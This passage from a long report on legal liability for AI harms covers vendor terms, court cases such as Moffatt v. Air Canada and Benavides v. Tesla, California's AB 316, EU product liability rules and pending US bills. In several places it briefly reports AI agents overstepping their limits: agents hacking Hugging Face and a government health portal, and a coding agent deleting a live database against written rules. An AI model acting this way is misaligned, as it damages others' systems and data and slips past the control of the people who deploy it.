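As of the latest reports, the courts have not resolved the dispute over misuse. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with other cases, 13 in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By early August another judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). His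 order dealt with how the litigation is organised and did not address what caused any of the deaths.

Pandit and colleagues object more broadly to blaming users. An output depends on the user's request, the model, and hidden instructions that the company adds, and users can change only the request. The researchers cite X's position that only users were responsible when people used Grok to produce sexual abuse images of children. Those users deserve severe blame for requesting the images, but X's position leaves out the people who decided what Grok would refuse.

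### Where the terms stop

A contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it. The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS did not accept Cursor's terms by buying PocketOS's software, so Cursor's cap would not by itself limit their claims against Anysphere, though an indemnity might still pass the cost back to PocketOS. Governments are not parties to these contracts either. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026.

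Consumer and product liability laws can override terms that a customer has accepted. OpenAI acknowledges in its consumer terms that some of its limits on liability may not apply everywhere, and it has separate terms for Europe. But a clause that a court would refuse to enforce can still leave a customer with the loss, because a customer who believes the clause is valid may never bring a claim.

Arbitration further reduces what outsiders learn. OpenAI and Anthropic require business customers to take most disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI also requires this of individuals, with some exceptions, but they have 30 days to opt out. Arbitrators usually work in private, so even a careful finding about why an agent failed may never reach an incident database. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told US senators in *Questions for the Record* (2025) that companies must not use "fine print"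 to keep such harm to young people secret.

### The case for limiting vendors' liability

Vendors have good reasons to limit their liability. Anthropic, for example, may not know which databases a customer's agent can reach, what the data is worth or whether the customer has backups. Customers often prefer to keep such information private. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to restrict how they use business customers' data, and few customers would want a vendor to inspect every system their agents use.

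Full compensation would also raise prices. Suppose one customer in 1,000 loses $2 million each year. The vendor's average cost would be $2,000 per customer, or about 8% of a $24,000 fee. If one customer in 100 lost that much, the average would be $20,000, or 83% of the fee. Careful customers would help pay for careless ones unless the vendor could tell them apart. Anthropic makes this argument in legal language by calling its limits "an essential basis of the bargain".

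Such limits are common outside AI too. ConductAtlas lists comparable provisions on 281 of the 343 platforms it follows. Large buyers can sometimes get better terms. A US government version of the agreement, approved in April (OpenAI, 2026), adds a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service. This modest concession does not change who pays for a deleted database, and a firm the size of PocketOS would probably have trouble negotiating even that.

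The argument from visibility is strongest when the loss depends on something only the customer knows, such as where it keeps its backups. It is weaker when the same model behaves badly for many customers, since the vendor may be the only one that can see the pattern. It is weaker still for ChatGPT, because OpenAI supplies the model and the harness and runs the service. OpenAI could count the referrals in Raine's conversations because it had the transcripts.

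## How courts and laws in force divide liability

When an AI system harms someone who never accepted its vendor's terms, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, courts apply general liability rules, most of which are much older than AI.

### Five rules that decide who pays

- **Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed that care. The claimant has to show what a careful party would have done differently.
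- **Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, in principle even if the manufacturer was careful. The defect can be in how the company made the product, how it designed it or what it failed to warn about.
- **Liability for an agent's acts** makes one party (the principal) answer for what another does on its behalf. An agent in this sense is a person or a company. An AI agent is neither, so the word means something different in court.
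- **Comparative fault** divides responsibility in percentages. If claimants were partly at fault themselves, they recover less.
- **Joint and several liability** lets a claimant collect the whole award from any one of the liable parties, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Where liability is only several, each party owes its own share and no more.

The choice between joint and several liability and several liability matters most when a defendant can't pay. Suppose a jury puts a loss at $100,000 and assigns 20% of the fault to a developer and 80% to a deployer that has gone bankrupt. The developer pays the full $100,000 under joint and several liability but only $20,000 under several liability, in which case the claimant doesn't recover the other $80,000.

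American courts generally don't let a business use negligence or product liability to recover purely financial losses caused by a product it bought, and leave those losses to the contract. A company in PocketOS's position would therefore probably be limited to what the terms it accepted allow, while someone physically injured by an AI system would not be.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

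In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument a "remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also said that the correct policy was one click away, but it did not explain why a customer should trust one part of its site more than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

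The decision is often cited for the rule that a deployer is responsible for its chatbot. It doesn't bind other courts, and it is a poor source on what went wrong because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The ruling would have been the same for a faulty model, an outdated document or a careless setting, since the airline owed its customers accurate information in every case. No one asked whether an outside supplier had built the chatbot. Air Canada could still have tried to recover the money from such a supplier, but C$812 was probably too little to justify the effort.

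### Workday and the employers it serves

A vendor may still be liable when the deployer is also responsible. Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

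American employment law mostly regulates employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But these statutes also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent. According to the complaint, employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting candidates, which their own staff used to do. Lin distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might use in hiring but does not take part in the decision. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because the company did not find workers for its customers.

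In May 2025 Lin also let the age claim go ahead as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The lawsuit was still going in early 2026. The two rulings decided only what Mobley may try to prove, not whether the tools discriminate.

Under Lin's reasoning, a vendor's exposure to liability depends on how much its customers delegate to it, which is a problem for companies that advertise how much their agents can do unsupervised. The vendor can be sued in addition to the employer, which remains subject to discrimination law even when it delegates its hiring. Mobley did not sue the employers, so the court won't have examined how each of them set up Workday's software when it decides the case, although a tool's results can vary greatly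 with those settings.

### Character.AI as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked. Her claims included product liability, and the defendants replied that the app was a service and its conversations were speech.

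In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the chats. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages. Garcia argued that such flaws made the harmful conversations possible.

That distinction let Garcia argue that the product was defective without proving why the model wrote any particular sentence, because age checks and content controls belong to the software around the model. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer, because Google allegedly helped build the underlying models into the app. If other courts agree, upstream providers could face claims from people who have never heard of them.

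However, Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a claim, and the ruling doesn't bind other judges. In January 2026, the families in this and several similar cases agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether a defect contributed to Setzer's death.

### Tesla's 33%

*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a jury. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

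The plaintiffs blamed three missing features. Geofencing would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road. A camera could have checked that he was paying attention. Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane might have stopped the car before it reached the SUV. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes these features in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), but argues that Tesla did not need them. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Their lead lawyer told the jury that even the name Autopilot was misleading, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

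In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss, as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those sums are Tesla's share. The jury had valued the losses at $129 million in total:

| | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
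|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides' estate | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. These fell on Tesla alone, and courts do not reduce them by the percentage of fault:

$42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

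So Tesla, at 33% of the responsibility, owes about 74% of the $329 million that the jury awarded in all.

Florida uses several liability in negligence and product liability cases, so Tesla does not owe McGee's $86.43 million share. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, and they can't collect the rest of his share from anyone else. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed all $129 million in compensation, less some credit for the settlement.

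The 33% is the jury's judgment of how responsibility should be divided between two parties, not a measure of how much of the crash Autopilot caused. If the plaintiffs were right, each party was a but-for cause of the entire crash, which would not have happened if McGee had watched the road or if Autopilot had been unable to run there. The figure doesn't show which missing feature mattered most, or how many crashes a better design would prevent. It also depends on who is on the verdict form, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Another jury might have chosen 25% or 45% on the same evidence, and each percentage point was worth $1.29 million.

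The Chamber's brief, which three other trade groups joined in July 2026, supports Tesla's appeal. It stresses that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time, and the brief argues that none of the three features (geofencing, driver-monitoring cameras and braking for objects outside the lane) was then standard. That argument is weaker for geofencing and cameras than for braking, because General Motors had been selling a car since 2017 whose driver assistance worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver's eyes. Braking for objects outside the lane involves a trade-off, because a car that brakes for phantom hazards may be hit from behind.

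The brief also objects that the punitive award is almost five times the compensatory damages against Tesla. That is correct for Tesla's share (200 ÷ 42.57 ≈ 4.7), but the award is only about 1.6 times the whole loss. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If based on Tesla's share, that limit would be about $128 million and would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million, but a limit based on the whole loss would change nothing. The 33% share the jury assigned to Tesla therefore affects punitive as well as compensatory damages, although nobody asked the jurors to set it for that purpose.

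Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in summer 2026, when the Chamber last updated its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California law would now bar Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

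Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong, and the defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Suppose a renter stranded by the PocketOS deletion sued Anysphere in a California court. AB 316 would stop Anysphere from defending itself by saying that the agent had chosen to delete the data, but Anysphere could argue that Railway should have delayed the deletion or that PocketOS should have kept its key elsewhere. If the renter sued PocketOS, PocketOS would face the same ban and could make similar arguments about its suppliers.

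A lawyer can still recast "the AI did it by itself" as "nobody could have predicted that the AI would do it", which is an argument about foreseeability. OpenAI has already described the Hugging Face attack in similar terms, as a rare and unexpected confluence of events. To answer that argument, a claimant would need evidence of what staff had seen before, such as the message board they noticed in May and again in June. AB 316 probably matters most at an earlier stage, where it keeps defendants from assigning part of the fault to the software, which would leave that share of the damages unpaid.

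### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further by changing what a claimant must prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) gives the date as 8 December, which matters only for products released on the 9th.

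The new directive explicitly covers software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. This could include a deployer that retrains a model. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates. They also can't avoid liability just because a product learned something new after its release, since courts must consider its ability to learn when they decide whether it was defective.

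The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built it into the product and it made the product defective. The component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the larger product or in the manufacturer's instructions. Suppose a consumer buys a coding agent whose maker rents its model from another company, and the agent deletes the family photos. If the model was defective, both companies may be liable, jointly and severally. If the model was sound and the harness gave it dangerous permissions, the model's developer has a defence. The consumer can collect the full damages from the agent's maker, and the two companies then have to argue between themselves over whether the model or the harness was at fault.

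Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order a company to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use.

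If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court must presume causation as well. A broader presumption covers technically complex products. If claimants would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, they need only show that it is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, and it will often have the logs and test results to do so. If it doesn't, the uncertainty now counts against the company rather than the injured person.

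Companies cannot contract out of liability under the directive, so a clause like OpenAI's and Anthropic's 12-month caps would have no effect on a claim. The manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same even if a third party's mistake contributed to the harm, though the injured person's own fault can reduce it.

However, the directive only lets individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used solely for work and data used for professional purposes. PocketOS could therefore claim nothing, and neither could Moffatt, whose lost refund was a purely financial loss, or Mobley, whose complaint is about discrimination. The directive would have been most useful in a case like Garcia's.

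Hennis concludes that liability under European law ends up following control, and that whoever instructs an agent is liable for what it does. That describes the AI Act's duties for deployers better than the directive. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if somebody else wrote the instruction, and a deployer that only uses the product is not liable. An injured person would have to sue that deployer under national negligence law, without the directive's presumptions, because the EU withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based liability.

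Each member state also has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. Until a state passes its law, people generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, a claimant would depend on judges interpreting the old law as closely in line with the directive as its wording allows, or would have to sue the state for the delay.

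### The FTC chair and the hammer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, answered a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes his answer. Ferguson promised to keep resisting the idea that AI tools "have wills and desires of their own". He compared them to a hammer and said the person who wields it should face the consequences. He said companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but the audit trails would show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it".

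This doesn't fit the facts of the best-documented case, though it is hardly controversial as a statement about who can be liable. OpenAI did tell its agents to hack something, but nobody told any of them to attack Hugging Face, and doing so went against their instructions. PocketOS's agent also broke written rules. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a better reason for holding companies responsible, which is that people supplied the access even where they did not order the act. Negligence law can assign liability on that basis, whereas under a rule based only on who gave the instruction, no one would be responsible for a deletion that nobody requested.

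As an FTC commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented when the agency acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company isn't liable merely because customers could misuse its product. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Brinsa notes that Ferguson did support a case brought the same day as Rytr's, against DoNotPay, for misleading customers about what its AI could do. Based on that record, a developer seems to face more risk from the FTC if it advertises safeguards it doesn't have than if its customers misuse a capable model.

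The Austin remarks are neither a rule nor a court ruling, but Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that they still create a de facto standard, under which companies will need logs of who authorised each task and with what permissions. This is a prediction about future cases, though it may be good advice. The FTC has since confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Its actions in that investigation will show more about its position than the speech did.

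Other American laws depend on what a person intended. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony in which Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agreed that agents are not independent of their creators but warned that hacking laws are poorly suited to them. The main federal hacking statute covers only intentional access to a computer. If staff at OpenAI never meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, treating the agents as tools makes the offence harder to prove, because a tool has no intent that could be attributed to the staff.

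### What lawsuits leave out

Court records contain sworn testimony and evidence that companies would never have published voluntarily, but most disputes end before any of it comes out. Garcia's did, and Tesla's could have. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the company rejected a $60 million settlement. Accepting it would have saved Tesla more than $180 million on the present judgment, and the jury would not have assigned it 33% of the fault. Dozens of similar cases are pending. Defendants have more reason to settle claims they expect to lose, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a fair sample of how often the technology was at fault.

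Claimants also choose whom to sue, usually according to who can pay and whom the law covers. Moffatt sued only the deployer and Mobley only the vendor, so the resulting decisions don't show that the missing party did nothing wrong. Florida partly corrects for this by letting juries assign fault to people who are not on trial, as one did with McGee, but those people have no one in court to contest their share.

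Access to records can also affect how liability is divided. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it could not find key data recorded around the time of the crash. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then located a copy on its own servers. The company denied hiding it. Without that recovery, the jury would have known less about what Autopilot had detected before the impact. The plaintiffs had the physical car, but someone harmed by a chatbot or a cloud-based agent has nothing comparable to examine and may depend on the defendant for the logs and the version of the model that was running that day.

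*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that state laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The attack did too little damage to meet the laws' harm thresholds, and an outsider would need OpenAI's own records to tell whether the attack met the laws' test for deception. Without a mandatory report, a claimant who wanted to know what OpenAI's staff had seen in May would have had to sue first and then request the documents.

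## Proposals to change who is liable

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that AI will be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Other supporters of President Trump's policy also prefer lawsuits to new safety rules. But few precedents settle whether the company that designed a system or the one that deployed it should pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

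Five American proposals, and a European one that never passed, would assign liability differently. Congress had enacted none of the five by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | What moves liability between developer and deployer | Can a contract waive it? | Status in December 2026 |
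|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises and dangerous defects | Deployers become liable if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse the system, or if the developer can't pay | No | In the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| RISE Act | Developers are immune when licensed professionals use their products | Developers lose immunity if they act recklessly or don't publish key documents | The bill has no rule on this | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
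| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, for hacking by agents | Each side has its own test | Not for criminal liability | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, for harm to third parties | Taking reasonable care would not protect the developer | Vendor terms don't bind third parties | Draft released in October 2026 |
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models, who would have a duty to guard against catastrophic risks | The duty falls on developers alone | Depends on the final text | Under negotiation, with no public text by mid-September |
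| EU AI Liability Directive | Any provider or deployer at fault | Liability follows whoever broke a duty | Left to national law | Withdrawn in 2025 |

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. A claimant could win by proving that the developer designed the product carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings or broke an explicit promise about it. The developer would also be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had "exercised all possible care".

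The bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody had designed what the model learned to do. A court could also infer that a product was defective without identifying the specific defect, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and other causes don't fully explain it. This might apply when an agent deletes a live database. However, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design would normally still have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which may require expert evidence about how the developer trained the model.

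Deployers would face much less risk under the bill. They would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. An employer that used a hiring tool carelessly, but as its developer intended, would not meet either test. State negligence law could still apply, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

If a claimant sued both the developer and such a deployer under the bill, the court would have to dismiss the deployer on request, as long as the developer was in the case and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer could owe everything the developer would have owed. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but would get little back if the developer was bankrupt.

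Developers could not use contracts to waive claimants' rights, rule out a forum such as a court, or "unreasonably" limit liability. This would probably end compulsory arbitration for these claims. Courts would have to decide whether a cap of 12 months' fees is unreasonable, and one that covers 1.2% of a $2 million loss would be hard to defend.

The text leaves important questions open:

- It is unclear whether a business like PocketOS could sue. The bill covers financial injury and lets companies be claimants, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general.
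- When both parties contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion it caused. That is contradictory, because a party that owes only its own portion is severally liable.
- The bill does not divide liability among developers. Anthropic and Anysphere would both be developers of PocketOS's agent, so a court would still have to decide between the model and the harness. The definition of an AI system is broad enough that Railway might arguably count as a developer too.

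The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the claimant sued afterwards. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says this raises concerns about fairness and due process.

### The RISE Act

The *RISE Act of 2025*, which Republican U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months before the AI LEAD Act, would move liability away from developers. It would make them immune from civil claims over errors their products make when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses those products to serve a client.

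To qualify, a developer would have to tell professionals about the product's known limits and failure modes. It would also have to publish a model card and a model specification. The card describes the training data, test results and risks. The specification includes the system prompt, any guiding document used in training and the instructions given to people who rate the model's answers. Developers could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. These documents would help outsiders tell a fault in the model from a fault in its instructions, which was hard to do from xAI's statements about Grok.

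A developer would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the product to fail. A developer that missed the deadline would lose immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update. Immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing, and claimants could still sue for fraud.

In the press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), Lummis denies that the bill grants "blanket immunity" and argues that professionals remain responsible for their advice. That is true, but the bill does not make professionals pay for every error that the developer no longer has to pay for. A doctor who checks an AI's recommendation with reasonable care but misses an error is generally not negligent. The injured patient could then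 recover nothing from either the doctor or the developer.

The bill would not have affected the PocketOS case, because American programmers generally don't need a professional licence. It also leaves developers and their business customers free to divide losses by contract. AIP's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

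### Bills prompted by rogue agents

In autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. Stanciuc quotes the University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, who worries that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

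The bill sets separate liability tests for operators and developers, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

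The developer's test would be fairly easy to meet in a case against a company like OpenAI, which could hardly deny knowing that agents it was testing on hacking exercises could hack. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The test may be too easy to meet for a criminal law, since criminal laws rarely punish people for what they should have known but didn't. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), written before the details came out, described a test that would be harder to meet, under which companies would be liable for "reckless" design.

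Reports conflict on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had, but LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* a day later that they planned to.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act the following week. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to help third parties sue developers. PocketOS's car rental customers are such third parties. However, the final bill would have to restrict indemnities to stop developers from passing the cost of these claims back to their own customers.

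At the Senate hearing where Hawley promoted his bill, the law professor Paul Ohm also recommended liability without proof of fault. According to LaCasse, Ohm would apply it to both developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious injury. His proposal covers a narrower range of harm than Trahan's, but it keeps deployers liable.

Another Senate proposal, which Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, focuses more on prevention than compensation. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. This duty would help injured people only if they could sue a company for breaching it, and as of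 mid-September the senators had not published a text that settles whether they could.

The draft would also override state AI laws. If it displaced California's AB 316, defendants there could again argue that an AI system had caused the harm autonomously. According to ArcaMax, a narrower House draft from June 2026 would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on its use or deployment. Courts would have had to decide whether a state law concerned a model's development or its deployment before applying it. For example, a law requiring agents to ask before deleting data could concern either, because a developer can train a model to ask and a deployer can set up the harness to require it.

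### The withdrawn European directive

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with the revision of the Product Liability Directive that takes effect this month. The revised directive covers defective products, while the AI Liability Directive would have covered fault by anyone, including a deployer that used a sound product badly.

Claimants would still have had to show that the provider or deployer had breached a duty of care, and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage. The link between the breach and the output is usually the hardest part to prove. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, courts could have presumed that it did unless the defendant showed otherwise. A deployer of a high-risk system could have breached its duty by not following the instructions for use. Courts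 could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed a breach if they refused.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive covered any victim and any damage that national law recognised, so businesses could have used it as well as individuals. But it dealt only with claims outside contracts and would not have removed the liability caps in a vendor's terms. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

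### The cheapest preventer

Law and economics scholars commonly argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The goal is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, so a fix is worth making only if it saves more than it costs.

The argument works well when only one party can reduce the risk. A deployer usually can't retrain a commercial model, and a model's developer can't control where its customers keep their keys. The argument is harder to apply when both parties can reduce the same risk.

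Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same agent and together expect to lose $10 million a year to its mistakes. The developer could spend $1 million on a fix that would remove 60% of these losses. The deployers could spend a total of $1.5 million restricting the agent's permissions, which would remove 70% of whatever losses remain.

| Who makes a fix | Cost of fixes | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
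| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer only | $1 million | $10 million × 0.4 = $4 million | $5 million |
| Deployers only | $1.5 million | $10 million × 0.3 = $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Both | $2.5 million | $10 million × 0.4 × 0.3 = $1.2 million | $3.7 million |

The total cost is lowest when both the developer and the deployers act. If only one side acts, it isn't obvious which is the cheapest preventer. The developer's fix on its own saves $6 for each dollar spent, compared with about $4.67 for the deployers' fixes, but the total cost is lower when the deployers are the ones who act.

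If the developer has to pay for all the losses, it will make its fix, because spending $1 million saves it $6 million. The deployers have no financial reason to spend $1.5 million on their fixes, even though this would prevent another $2.8 million in losses, because the developer will compensate them. The total stays at $5 million. A contract could make compensation depend on the deployers' fixes, but a ban on waivers might prevent that. The AI LEAD Act could lead to this result if businesses can sue, because it has no rule that reduces damages when claimants were careless themselves, though courts might add one.

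If deployers bear all the losses, as they nearly do under vendors' current terms, each will spend $1,500 to save $7,000, and together they will still lose $3 million a year. The developer could prevent $1.8 million of that with a $1 million fix, but it has no reason to pay for the fix unless safer products win it more customers. Without the fix, the total cost stays at $4.5 million.

No deployer would spend $1 million on the fix alone to save $1,800 a year, but the deployers could try to pay the developer for it together. Each would contribute $1,000 and gain $1,800 a year. The fix improves the agent for everyone, though, so a deployer that refuses to contribute gets the $1,800 anyway. If many refuse, the others have to pay more, and fewer than 556 contributors would together pay more than they gain. The deployers would also have to find one another, agree on the fix and check that the developer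 had made it. Organising the payment is not worthwhile if it costs more than $800 per deployer, because together they gain only $800,000 after paying for the fix.

Splitting every loss in fixed percentages does not work here either. Once the deployers have made their fixes, the developer will make its own only if it bears enough of the $1.8 million that the fix would save:

$1 million ÷ $1.8 million ≈ 56%

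The deployers will add their fixes to the developer's only if they bear enough of the remaining $2.8 million saving:

$1.5 million ÷ $2.8 million ≈ 54%

These shares add up to more than 100%, so no fixed split gives both sides a reason to act. If the split is 50/50, a side that expects the other to make a fix does better by doing nothing.

A standard of care for each side can solve this. If the developer must pay for losses whenever it skips a worthwhile fix, it will make the fix. The deployers then bear the remaining losses, so they have a reason to make their own worthwhile fixes, which brings the total down to $3.7 million. Negligence law works roughly like this, and the Hawley–Murphy bill does something similar for hacking by testing each side separately. But a court needs to know which fixes were available, what they cost and how much harm they would have prevented. Liability without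 fault avoids most of those questions, but it could weaken one side's reason to be careful.

The example also assumes that deployers suffer the losses. If the agent harms their customers or strangers instead, and the law doesn't make anyone pay, neither the developer nor the deployer has much financial reason to fix anything.

### Objections and replies

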